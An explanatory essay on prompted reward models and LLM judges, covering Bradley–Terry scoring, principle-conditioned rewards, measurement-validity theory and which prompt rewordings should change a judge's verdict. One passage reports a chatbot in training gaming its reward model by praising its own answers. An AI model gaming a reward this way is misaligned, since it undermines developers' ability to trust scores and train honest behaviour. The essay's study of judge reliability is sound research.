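# Does a prompted reward model measure the same construct across framings?

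## What a prompted reward model is

A prompted reward model is a language model that scores or compares answers according to a written instruction in its prompt. The instruction can be one word, such as "clarity", or a list of rules with exceptions. Developers use the scores to train and evaluate other language models. A language model that evaluates answers is also called a judge. Developers can change what earns a high score by editing the instruction, without collecting new training data.

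*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes a case in which a rewording that should have changed nothing reversed a judge's verdict. An AI agent had taken material from a public-health website and republished it in a blog post. Human annotators had labelled the episode safe under both a strict and a lenient standard. The judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, read a log of the agent's actions together with a written safety policy and returned "safe" on each of three runs. The researchers then replaced some of the policy's wording with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". Three annotators had certified that this version kept the force, scope, exceptions and risk threshold of the original. The verdict changed to "unsafe", on the ground that the agent had not checked its right to use copyrighted text. When the researchers instead put the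 original policy into the passive voice, the verdict stayed "safe", and the judge's explanation described a harmless educational task.

Weng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. But the agent's conduct was the same throughout, and the annotators judged that the rule was too, so the case raises the question of whether a prompted reward model still measures the same thing when only the framing changes.

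### Learning a score from preferences

The classic reward model receives no written criterion. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and a network learns to give each answer a number that fits those choices. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a question x and answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B),

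P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A an 82 percent chance of winning the comparison. Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises B's score and lowers A's.

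The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would fit this pair exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5. Training therefore doesn't tie a given score to the same level of quality across questions. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of −14.5, which has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same question. The paper also points out that preference data record which answer won but not why. On some Reddit forums the most upvoted comment is the funniest, while on StackExchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. A network trained on both sets of votes learns some unstated mixture of humor and correctness.

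### Writing the criterion down

A prompted reward model takes a principle p as input, in addition to the question x and the answer y. The principle is a criterion in plain language, and the score becomes r(x, y, p). Researchers usually call a set of several criteria a rubric. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward from a rubric as a weighted sum, Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where s is the score on criterion c_k and w_k is the weight of that criterion.

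The model may return a number, for example from 1 to 10, often after a paragraph of reasoning. It may return a verdict, such as safe or unsafe for a single answer (a pointwise judgment) or A or B for two answers side by side (a pairwise one). Or the developer can skip the written reply and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible replies. Wang and colleagues do this. Their model receives a question, an answer and a principle, and has to predict whether the answer fulfils the principle. The reward is

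r(x, y, p) = log P(Yes | x, y, p) − log P(No | x, y, p).

If "Yes" has probability 0.90 and "No" has 0.05, the reward is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, the reward is log(0.60/0.30), or about 0.7. Both answers would get the same reward if it were based only on the word "Yes".

Under Bradley and Terry's formula, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one answer beats the other. Under the Yes/No formula, a single score is the log-odds that an answer satisfies the principle, ignoring replies other than "Yes" and "No". A score of zero therefore means that "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, whereas zero has no fixed meaning in the older model. Even so, scores are comparable across questions only if the standard for "Yes" is the same for every question and every phrasing of the principle, which the formula does not guarantee.

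### From SALMON to RLBFF

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, used written principles to produce preference labels, then trained a reward model on those labels without including the principles in its input. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) added the principles to the reward model's input, under the heading "Judging Principles". A language model first compared pairs of answers under one principle at a time. The researchers then trained the reward model on pairs that came with a random selection of principles, some of them reversed, and took the label from the principle that separated the two answers most. An answer that wins when the principle is to be concise can therefore lose when the principle is to be evasive.

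In preliminary runs, the chatbot in training collected reward by praising its own answers. The usual remedy is to gather new human preferences. Sun and colleagues instead kept the same reward model and added a principle against self-praise, which they report worked markedly well. Their method depends on scores that change with the wording of the principles, at least when the wording adds a new requirement.

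Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes out its judgments. It generates its own principles to suit each question and its answers, writes a critique based on those principles, and then scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning on comparisons, the model received a reward of +1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

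Before building the system, Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of principles matters. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored answers with them, four times for each item. The researchers kept the principles whose scores agreed with the known right answer, then gave two judges either no principles, principles the judge had generated itself, or the filtered set. The figures are percentages of correct choices on difficult chat comparisons (Chat Hard) and on a test of instruction-following (IFEval).

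| Judge and test set | No principles | Self-generated | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-generated principles barely help and that filtered ones help significantly. However, the weaker judge, Gemma-2-27B, gained almost five points on Chat Hard from its own principles. The second conclusion needs a larger qualification, because the filter used the right answers to select principles that were already known to produce correct scores. A developer facing new questions has no such filter. The experiment does show that the same judge, reading the same answers, reaches different results under different principles. On Chat Hard, Gemma-2-27B scored four points higher with the filtered principles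 than with its own, and almost nine points higher than with none.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) are one of two other groups that objected to leaving the principles to the model. In *RewardAnything*, they argue that different rankings of the same answers can each be reasonable, depending on what the user wants. For example, a customer-service bot should be brief, while a research assistant should be thorough. Their model computes a score S(P, Q, X) for an answer X to a question Q under a principle P that the user states, and it scores and ranks a whole group of answers at once. They wrote 200 principles by hand, in five categories (content, structure, tone, logic and style), and used 50 of them in a benchmark called RABench. Four language models supplied the reference rankings, and two human annotators checked each ranking, which left 1,002. Because the 50 principles are distinct, RABench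 measures whether a reward model adapts to a new criterion, but not whether it scores consistently when the same criterion is reworded.

Wang and colleagues, whose Yes/No formula appears above, derived their principles from written comments that annotators had made on some 40,000 pairs of answers. They had a language model extract short criteria from the comments, each with a yes or no attached, such as "code readability: no". Annotators often worded the same complaint differently, using terms such as "correctness", "accuracy" and "accuracy of information". The researchers therefore kept a criterion only if every other annotator of the same answer had produced one of closely similar meaning, as measured by a second model. This filter treats near-synonyms as a single criterion, but it does not test whether the finished reward model gives an answer the same score under "accuracy" as under "correctness".

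The stated principle affects the results. When Wang and colleagues used "accuracy of information" for every test item instead of a principle chosen for each category, the share of correct choices on the benchmark JudgeBench fell from 76.3 to 70.9 percent. On their own PrincipleBench, where one answer fulfils a given principle and the other does not, the model chose correctly in 91.6 percent of cases. But a Bradley–Terry model that was given no principle reached 89.5 percent. This suggests that in most of these pairs, the answer that fulfilled the principle was also the better one by a general standard of quality. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the criterion it was given.

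*AdaPRA* (2026) takes rubrics as input and uses them to judge long sequences of actions by AI agents. It can also revise those rubrics, so the wording of the criterion may change while the system is in use. Shan and Shao call rubrics "prompted specifications" and note that their wording, formatting and output schema can all affect the scores.

### What people do with the scores

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take in generated text and return a judgment of its quality. The two research communities seldom cite each other, but the same prompted model can serve as either a reward model or a metric. Its scores have three main uses.

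One use of a prompted reward model's scores is to rank models by comparing their average scores over many answers. Another is to decide whether a single answer or a whole system passes, which requires a score that reaches a fixed threshold. Weng and colleagues note that safety benchmarks treat judges' verdicts as a stand-in for the truth, and that model rankings and deployment decisions depend on them.

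The remaining use is to train a policy, the model that produces the answers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B this way, and its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with a Bradley–Terry reward model raised it only to 47.5. The policy received the scores but not the principles, so any effect of the principles' phrasing reached it through the scores.

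### Construct, reliability, validity and framing

A driving test is meant to measure whether a person can drive safely. That ability is the construct, the attribute that a score is supposed to reflect. Nobody can observe it directly, so the examiner infers it from forty minutes of driving. The test is reliable if a candidate who retakes it a week later, with no change in skill, gets the same result. It is valid if the result reflects the ability to drive safely. If every test in a town follows one route and the candidates memorise it, their results may repeat perfectly but reflect knowledge of the route instead. The test would then be reliable but not valid. Accounts of what validity requires differ, but this working definition is enough to begin with.

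For a prompted reward model, the construct might be helpfulness or compliance with a safety policy. Developers can easily check reliability by running the same prompt again, and can improve it by averaging the runs, but averaging does not improve validity. In an audit of essay grading by language models, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that repeated calls made a judge's score more stable but no more accurate. Two of the models correlated equally well with human graders, yet their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. At least one of them was therefore far off about how good the essays were, even though both agreed with people about which essays were better.

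A reward model can also reach a correct verdict for poor reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared critiques written by reward models with critiques written by humans, and found that 20 to 30 percent of correct pairwise choices came with a flawed critique. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly by luck or because of an irrelevant feature. The comparison relied on a language model, and a written critique may not reveal what produced the choice. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat accuracy under one prompt as proof of validity.

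Framing covers everything in the request for a judgment except the answer under judgment. In the driving test it would be the examiner's form: its phrasing, its language, and whether it has boxes to tick or marks out of ten. For a prompted reward model, the main kinds are these:

- the wording of the instruction, including synonyms, active or passive voice, and the place where an exception stands;
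- the language of the instruction;
- the layout of the input, such as the order of two answers, or a version number at the top of a policy;
- the answer format, such as yes or no against a scale from 1 to 10, one answer at a time against two, or all criteria in one call against a separate call for each.

A prompted reward model's verdict should not depend on how the prompt is worded, provided that the different wordings ask about the same thing. Whether they do is harder to check than it looks. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) presents two prompts as equivalent, one asking whether a reply is "understandable" and the other whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A patient reader can understand a dense legal clause that is not easy to comprehend, so a judge that answers "Yes" to the first prompt and "No" to the second may have answered both correctly.

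## What it takes for two scores to measure the same construct

Suppose a law firm uses a judge model to score the same thousand draft client letters twice, once with the question "Is this letter understandable?" and once with "Is this letter clear and easy to comprehend?" Whether the two sets of scores measure the same attribute depends on both the scores and what it means to measure an attribute. Psychologists have disagreed about what it means since the 1920s, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about the firm's scores.

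### Four accounts of validity

Operationalism is the view that a concept means no more than the operations that measure it. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, traces it to a 1927 work by the physicist Percy Bridgman. On this view, "intelligence" is a name for the steps that lead to a score on a particular test, such as the Stanford-Binet. The firm's two questions are different procedures, so they would define different concepts, as would two prompts that differed only by a comma. No rewording could preserve a construct. The judge's scores could also never be wrong, even if an unreadable letter got top marks, because "clear" would mean whatever this prompt scores as clear.

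Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, allow for that kind of error. They say a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a system of laws that connects constructs to one another and to things people can observe. They imagine a test X that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, but a test of academic ambition could produce the same result. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These additional results support the anxiety interpretation and weaken the case for ambition.

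On this account, very different procedures can measure the same thing if the network ties them to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although they cannot measure both the same way. The law firm would look at how each set of scores relates to other facts about the letters. If "understandable" predicted whether clients could answer questions about a letter, and "easy to comprehend" predicted how long they took to read it, the two prompts would occupy different places in the network. Cronbach and Meehl also mention a human version of the framing problem. When people's scores change because the directions ask them to impress an employer instead of telling the truth, the change limits how valid the test can be.

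The weak point of the account is the network. Cronbach and Meehl admit that psychology's laws are vague and incomplete. Borsboom considers that fatal, because if intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behavior, many attributes fit the description. Language models used as judges usually have an even thinner network. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews commonly cited work on these judges and finds that early studies defended them mainly by correlating their scores with human ratings. That correlation is only one relation in a network, and many different constructs could produce it.

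Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, replace the network with two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Even a very high correlation does not meet the second condition. Borsboom's dissertation, which argues for the same view at greater length, gives the example of thunder and lightning. The loudness of the thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of the flash, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a microphone that records the thunder still doesn't measure light.

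For the law firm, both prompts measure clarity if making a letter clearer raises its score under each. Researchers can test this more directly for a judge than for an IQ test, because an editor can tangle the sentences of a clear letter, keep its length and content the same, and submit both versions. Nobody can raise a person's intelligence by a chosen amount without changing anything else about them.

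This standard is easy to meet, though, because Borsboom holds that validity is all or nothing. He treats how well a test measures as a separate question, which covers reliability, bias and measurement invariance. A judge whose scores followed a letter's length closely and its clarity only weakly would still count as a measure of clarity. Two prompts could then measure the same construct and still disagree about a large share of the letters.

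*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, rather than of the test. Messick argues that researchers have to keep testing whether a score's meaning carries over from one setting to another. A score can misrepresent a construct by leaving out part of it or by responding to something irrelevant. What counts as irrelevant depends on what the score is meant to measure. For example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct from the standards of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics.

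Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turns this approach into a procedure. The tester writes out the inferences that lead from a score to a decision, which Kane calls the interpretive argument, and then collects evidence on the most doubtful steps. The firm might argue that because the judge answered "Yes", a typical client would understand the letter, and so the firm can send it without a lawyer rereading it. Evidence for those steps under one prompt does not necessarily apply to the other. Both prompts might be good enough for catching gibberish, while only the stricter one supports a promise of plain English. Whether they are interchangeable therefore depends on what the firm wants to use them for.

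### A sceptical argument

A sceptic can turn the causal account against the whole idea of a construct that survives rewording:

1. A score measures an attribute only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the score.
2. If different attributes drive the score under two framings, the framings measure different things.
3. A prompted reward model has no target apart from its prompt.

So when the prompt changes, there is no single construct for the change to preserve.

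The flexibility that makes these models useful also supports the third premise. SALMON's reward model could reward different qualities under different principles without any change to its weights, and nothing in the network marks one of those qualities as the one it is supposed to measure. The sceptic reasons that if the prompt alone determines what the model measures, a new prompt changes what it measures.

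### Scores without a single cause

Messick and Kane offer a way to resist premise 1. If validity belongs to interpretations and uses, a score might be valid for a purpose without measuring any single attribute. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, for example, is a questionnaire designed to predict psychiatric diagnoses. Borsboom points out that the best items for prediction tend to measure different things, since an item that measures only what the others already do adds nothing to the prediction. A company might likewise want a reward model whose scores predict which customers will come back. After rewording the prompt, the company would only need to check that the scores still predicted this.

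The reply works for scores used only for prediction. It helps less when a developer reports that 93 percent of a model's answers are "safe", because that claim describes an attribute of the answers. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it. Borsboom illustrates the difference with a well-known intelligence test that comes in a box heavy enough to hit people with. The test's usefulness for that purpose has no bearing on whether it measures intelligence. Messick would also reject the reply, since on his account the case for a use rests partly on evidence about the construct.

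Premise 1 has a gap when scores are composites. Sociologists compute socioeconomic status from indicators such as salary, education and neighborhood. Borsboom calls this indexing rather than measurement, because the indicators determine the status and not the other way round. A rubric's weighted total can also be an index, in which case "overall quality" doesn't have to exist as a separate attribute that causes the total. Two framings compute the same index if they combine the same criteria with the same weights, but whether they measure the same construct has to be asked of each criterion. An index is easy to change by accident, because a prompt that lists accuracy first may lead the judge to give it more weight in an overall verdict, even though the criteria are the same.

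For a single criterion that a developer claims to measure, premise 1 is reasonable.

### Overlapping causes

Premise 2 is true if the scores under the two framings have no cause in common. If one prompt's scores depended only on clarity and the other's only on length, the two prompts would measure different things. But rewording a prompt will more often change only some of the attributes that affect its scores. The causal account doesn't require an attribute to be the only influence on a score. An early open-tube thermometer measures temperature even though air pressure also affects its reading.

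Two scores can draw most of their variance from the same trait and still rank a pair of letters in opposite orders. In an invented example, C, L and F are a letter's clarity, length and formality. They are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is 0.8C + 0.6L under the first prompt and 0.8C + 0.6F under the second. Clarity accounts for 64 percent of the variance in both scores (0.8² = 0.64), and the correlation between them is also 0.64. A fairly clear, short and formal letter, with C = 0.5, L = −1 and F = 1, scores −0.2 under the first prompt and 1.0 under the second. A letter that is average on all three traits scores 0 under both, so it ranks above the first letter under the first prompt and below it under the second.

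Both prompts measure clarity, yet they give opposite verdicts. Premise 2 is therefore false as the sceptic states it, but that doesn't make the firm's scores comparable.

Nobody knows the formula for a real test, but Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough limits on the share of a score that belongs to the construct. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant (0.40² = 0.16), which leaves at most 84 percent for creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then creativity's share is tentatively at least 36 percent (0.60² = 0.36). With limits that wide, two tests could both reasonably be called creativity tests and still differ a good deal in what they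 measure.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, describes a case in which two overlapping scores led to different conclusions. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. An earlier, unpublished version of the study used a judge that flagged any statement incompatible with the facts. The rate of flagged facts rose from 0.289 when the agents worked without messages to 0.554 when each saw everything the others wrote, which made it look as if the error was spreading from agent to agent.

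But an agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has mentioned a wrong destination without asserting it. Rodrigues had three judges label the saved outputs again, separating wrong values that an output asserted from those it attributed to someone else. If H_A is the rate of assertions and H_T the rate of attributions, the original kind of judge estimates their sum:

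H_M = H_A + H_T.

The two scores share the component H_A, the rate of assertions. Sharing messages raised the rate of mentions, H_M, by 0.1996. Assertions changed by −0.0208 (95 percent interval −0.0458 to 0.0041), and attributions added 0.2204. The apparent contagion was almost entirely agents reporting a teammate's mistake, and Rodrigues withdrew the claim that errors had spread.

No human has validated the labels used in the re-scoring, only ten trials used full message-sharing, and one judge found a small rise in assertions (0.0246) under one paraphrase of the labeling prompt. Still, the case shows why an overlap between two scores may be harmless in one set of answers but seriously misleading in another. A model writing alone seldom quotes anyone else's errors, so counting mentions gives nearly the same result as counting assertions. The two counts diverge once agents discuss each other's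 work. Confirming that the scores agree on single-model answers would not have warned a developer of this.

### Where the target comes from

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which amounts to operationalism applied to prompts. If premise 3 were true, the reversed verdict on the republished health material would not be puzzling, because both verdicts would be correct by definition. But the annotators who worked with Weng and colleagues could certify that the synonyms preserved the policy's meaning, because that meaning did not depend on how the judge responded to the policy.

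The target can therefore come from the person who wrote the prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a scheme from political science that starts with a background concept, the whole range of things people mean by a word such as "safety". Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, the definition they adopt for their purposes, and then build a measure that produces scores. A prompt is part of the measure. Two prompts have the same target if they are meant to measure the same systematized concept, though either can fail to capture it.

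Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, draws a related distinction between using a language model as a research tool and studying the model itself. A researcher who asks whether a model is anxious has to show that the model has something like anxiety to measure. When the model only classifies texts, the researcher is measuring a property of the texts. A judge is normally used this way, so its scores have to respond to the clarity of the letters, but the judge doesn't need an inner trait of clarity.

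This answer to premise 3 depends on the author having a definite concept in mind, and often the author doesn't. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three studies of judges that all labelled their results "fluency on SummEval", a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The original annotators had received a definition of fluency (well-written, grammatical individual sentences) and rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the three studies gave its judge that definition, with scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 100. Another used its own definition, which added spelling, punctuation and word choice, and a scale from 1 to 3. The third gave no definition and asked which summary was more fluent "relative to the passage", which might lead the judge to consider faithfulness to the source as well.

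A simple way to check whether a target is definite is to ask the author to rule on difficult cases before seeing any scores. The law firm, for example, might have to decide whether a dense clause in a letter counts as clear if a patient client could work it out. If the firm decides, it has fixed part of the target, and at least one of its two prompts may turn out to measure that target poorly. If it has no view, the prompts have no common target for that letter, though they may still have one for letters that are clearly readable or clearly unreadable. Premise 3 can therefore be wrong about most of a dataset and nearly right about the rest.

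Human preferences could also supply the target. A developer may care about which answer users would choose, even if no one can define what makes it better. That target is also outside the prompt, which is enough to refute premise 3, but framing can still affect it because annotators read instructions too. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found that researchers often defined the same criterion differently or not at all. If the human rating depends on the form annotators fill in, the developer has to specify which form, so the framing problem already arises in defining the target.

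Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that raters can agree perfectly on scores that reflect something other than the intended capability, for instance when a test simulates its users badly and every rater sees the same distorted conversations.

Some evidence also suggests that the prompt controls the target less than premise 3 implies. Chehbouni and colleagues report research in which language models often applied their own understanding of common criteria instead of the definitions in their prompts, and mixed up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. A judge with a fixed idea of fluency might return very stable scores under ten different definitions. The sceptic would then be wrong that every prompt creates its own construct, but the stable construct would be the model's, not the developer's. Stability across framings is reassuring only after someone has checked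 that the scores follow the intended attribute. If a change in definition changes the correct score, the judge's score should change too.

### When several ratings are defensible

Careful readers would disagree about some letters even after the firm had defined "clear". Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. These letters have no single correct verdict, so it is harder to say what should stay the same when the framing changes.

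Sometimes the division comes from an ambiguous criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. If half the firm's lawyers take "clear" to mean clear to a patient reader and half take it to mean clear at first sight, they are rating two constructs, and the average of their ratings measures neither. If a judge's verdict changes with the prompt, the judge may have switched from one sense to the other, and the remedy is to choose one sense or score both.

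In other cases the raters share a definition, but the letter is borderline. One option is to count more than one rating as correct. If "Yes" and "No" are both acceptable, a judge that gives "Yes" under one prompt and "No" under another is correct both times. Its inconsistency can still be unfair if one client's letter passes and an equally borderline one fails because a word in the prompt was replaced with a synonym.

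The other option is to preserve the spread of opinion. Suppose six of ten lawyers call a letter clear. One prompt yields "Yes" in 60 of 100 runs, a second in 61, and a third in all 100. The third prompt always matches the majority verdict, but it fails to reproduce the spread because it turns a close call into a certainty. However, a judge that reproduces the spread will often give different verdicts on the same letter. Two independent runs of the first prompt disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, even though the framing is the same. A single verdict from each prompt would therefore reveal almost nothing about how the wording affects the judgment of this letter. The comparison has to be between distributions over many runs, which is also the form that measurement invariance takes.

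The right option depends on what the firm needs from the score. If every letter must either go out or go back, the firm can add a rule for close calls, such as sending a letter back unless nearly all readers would find it clear. The rule makes the target definite again, so the scores from the three prompts can be right or wrong.

Researchers usually check judges against one human label per item, which hides this choice. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study by Elangovan and colleagues, who showed that when annotators are very uncertain, the correlation between a judge and the human labels can look artificially high. A good correlation is therefore the weakest evidence for borderline items, where a different wording is most likely to change the verdict.

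## Which changes of framing should move the score

If someone at the law firm replaces a word in the judge's prompt with a synonym, the verdict on each letter should stay the same, but if they add a requirement, some verdicts should change. The number of changed verdicts is therefore hard to interpret until someone has established how the edit affected the correct verdicts.

### A definition for answers, extended to instructions

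Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, classify edits by their effect on the correct verdict. They write J(x, c) for the verdict that a judge gives on an item x under a criterion c, and y*(x, c) for the correct verdict. An edit T turns the item x into Tx. The edit is construct-preserving if

y*(Tx, c) = y*(x, c)

for every item in the domain of interest, and construct-changing if y*(Tx, c) ≠ y*(x, c). The class depends on the criterion. Rewriting a sentence in a more formal style preserves the construct when the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence, but changes it when the criterion is tone.

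This definition concerns edits to the item, with the criterion held fixed. For a change of framing, we instead hold the item x fixed and let an edit U turn the instruction c into Uc. The edit preserves the construct if y*(x, Uc) = y*(x, c) for every item the judge will score.

Edits to an instruction require two adjustments. First, an edit rarely changes the correct verdict on every item. If the firm raises its standard from "clear" to "very clear", gibberish still fails. It therefore makes sense to call an edit construct-changing if the correct verdict differs for at least one item, and to expect a new verdict only on those items. Second, an edit can change what the replies mean, as when a scale gets more points. Let g be the rule that translates replies under the new instruction back into replies under the old one. The edit then preserves the construct if g(y*(x, Uc)) = y*(x, c) for every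 item x. For a synonym swap, g leaves every reply unchanged.

The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it should move the score. Chen and colleagues point out that changing two words in a quantifier can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a paragraph may not. Similarly, deleting "not" from an instruction can reverse it, while rewriting a whole page in another style may not change what it asks for. Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for reading the two versions. "Must cite a source" and "must not cite a source" share a topic and nearly all their words but give opposite instructions. Subasic and colleagues used paraphrased prompts with an average similarity of 0.93, as measured by a model that compares sentence meanings, but the similarity between two prompts did not predict how well a judge's verdicts agreed across them.

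### Who decides that two versions are equivalent

A language model can sort the edits faster and more cheaply than people can, but it may miss the same differences in meaning as the judge. If both miss that deleting "may" makes a claim stronger, the sorting model will label the edit harmless, and the judge's unchanged score will be counted as correct.

Chen and colleagues ran into this while building their test. They used one family of models to write the edits, a second to check them and a third as judges. In an early version, an edit meant to make a claim too strong entered the test only if the checking model classified the edited claim as stronger. The checking model rejected all 12 such edits that had passed the other checks. Each time, it identified the change but labeled it unimportant. That version would have kept only the edits that a model could already detect, which would have made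 the judges look more sensitive than they were. In the final version, people decided which sentence overstated its claim, and the researchers recorded the model's verdict without using it to select edits.

The same problem can make a good judge appear unstable. If the model that certifies paraphrases treats "should" and "must" as synonyms, it will label a real change of rule as a paraphrase, and the judge's correct change in score will look like an error.

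People don't always agree either. In Chen and colleagues' study, three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences, and any two of them agreed on 85 percent of the pairs on average. Agreement was only 40 percent for edits that added a description of something already named in the sentence (such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles"). One annotator consistently thought the extra description made the sentence claim more, and the other two seldom did. The researchers had set a minimum of 75 percent agreement in advance, so they dropped this kind of edit from the test. Their guidelines did not cover whether a more precise name counts as a larger claim.

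Weng and colleagues had three annotators check each rewritten policy for changes in six properties, including the burden of proof and the default when evidence is lacking. They accepted a rewrite only if all three annotators found all six properties unchanged. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) recommends having two experts confirm that the prompts are equivalent before anyone collects scores. The timing matters because a researcher who has seen a verdict change can easily find a difference in meaning to explain it.

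### Hard cases

Suppose a policy says that an agent "must not" open customer records without need, and an editor changes this to "should avoid". Weng and colleagues classify the edit as a change in the force of the rule. An agent that opened one record by mistake and closed it at once might be unsafe under the original but safe under the revision, while an agent that published the records would be unsafe under both. The edit therefore changes the construct only for minor breaches, and it can move a correct verdict only from "unsafe" to "safe". A verdict that moves from "safe" to "unsafe" when the rule is loosened counts against the judge, even if nobody can say exactly how much "should avoid" tolerates. Some organisations write "should" when they mean "must". For them the two versions are equivalent, but the judge can be expected to treat them that way only if the prompt explains this usage.

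Moving an exception to the front of a policy does not change what the policy permits. "Agents must not send files outside the company, except to auditors" permits the same conduct as a policy that states the auditors' exception first and then the ban. Weng and colleagues certified such moves as equivalent, on the understanding that order implies no priority. They concede that the move may change which obligation stands out to a reader, so they treat their count of unreasonable verdict changes as an upper limit. But what stands out does not affect what is permitted, so a judge that overlooks a ban because the exception came first has made a mistake.

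The order of rules can matter in other documents. In a firewall's list of rules, the first rule that matches a connection usually decides what happens to it, so moving an exception to the top can change the result. A prompt should state whether its rules work this way. An editor can also accidentally change the default by turning "unsafe unless the log shows otherwise" into "safe unless the log shows otherwise". These two rules give opposite verdicts when the log is incomplete.

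An added criterion normally changes the construct. Kishore calls the result "a different instrument, not a different prompt". The correct verdict changes for every answer that meets the old criteria but fails the new one, which is why Sun and colleagues could use an added principle to stop their chatbot from praising itself. Even a redundant criterion can change which answer wins if the final score is an average. In an invented example, answer A gets 10 for accuracy and 4 for style, and answer B gets 6 and 9, so B wins by 7.5 to 7.0. An editor then adds "contains no false statements", which the judge scores exactly as it scored accuracy. A now wins by 8.0 to 7.0 because accuracy counts twice.

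Changing "Which answer is better?" to "Which answer is worse?" should reverse the reply, so a judge that chose A should now choose B. Once the translation rule g swaps the two letters, the verdict is the same as before, so the edit preserves the construct. A script that compares the raw letters would rate a judge that always picks the first answer as perfectly stable and a competent judge as completely unstable. The swap works only for two answers without ties. Among four answers, naming the worst leaves open which of the other three is best. Even with two, a judge might take "worse" to mean "has the more serious fault" and pick an answer that is better overall but contains one dangerous error. The prompt's author can prevent this by defining "worse" as lower in overall quality.

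Extending a scale from 3 points to 7 keeps the question the same but leaves no obvious match between the old scores and the new ones. A 2 on the short scale might correspond to 3, 4 or 5 on the long one, or only to 4. A letter that moves from 2 to 5 has kept its score if the first match is right, but has improved if the second is. Both matches are reasonable, so the author has to choose one, ideally by describing what each point means. Without that choice, a tester can still check the order of the letters. If one letter scored 3 and another 1 on the short scale, the long scale shouldn't reverse them, though it may separate letters that used to tie.

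A longer scale may not give finer scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that, given the same 5-point scale, one judge may use all five values while another effectively uses only three. A fixed conversion between scales can therefore suit one judge but misrepresent another's scores.

### A new instrument or the same one

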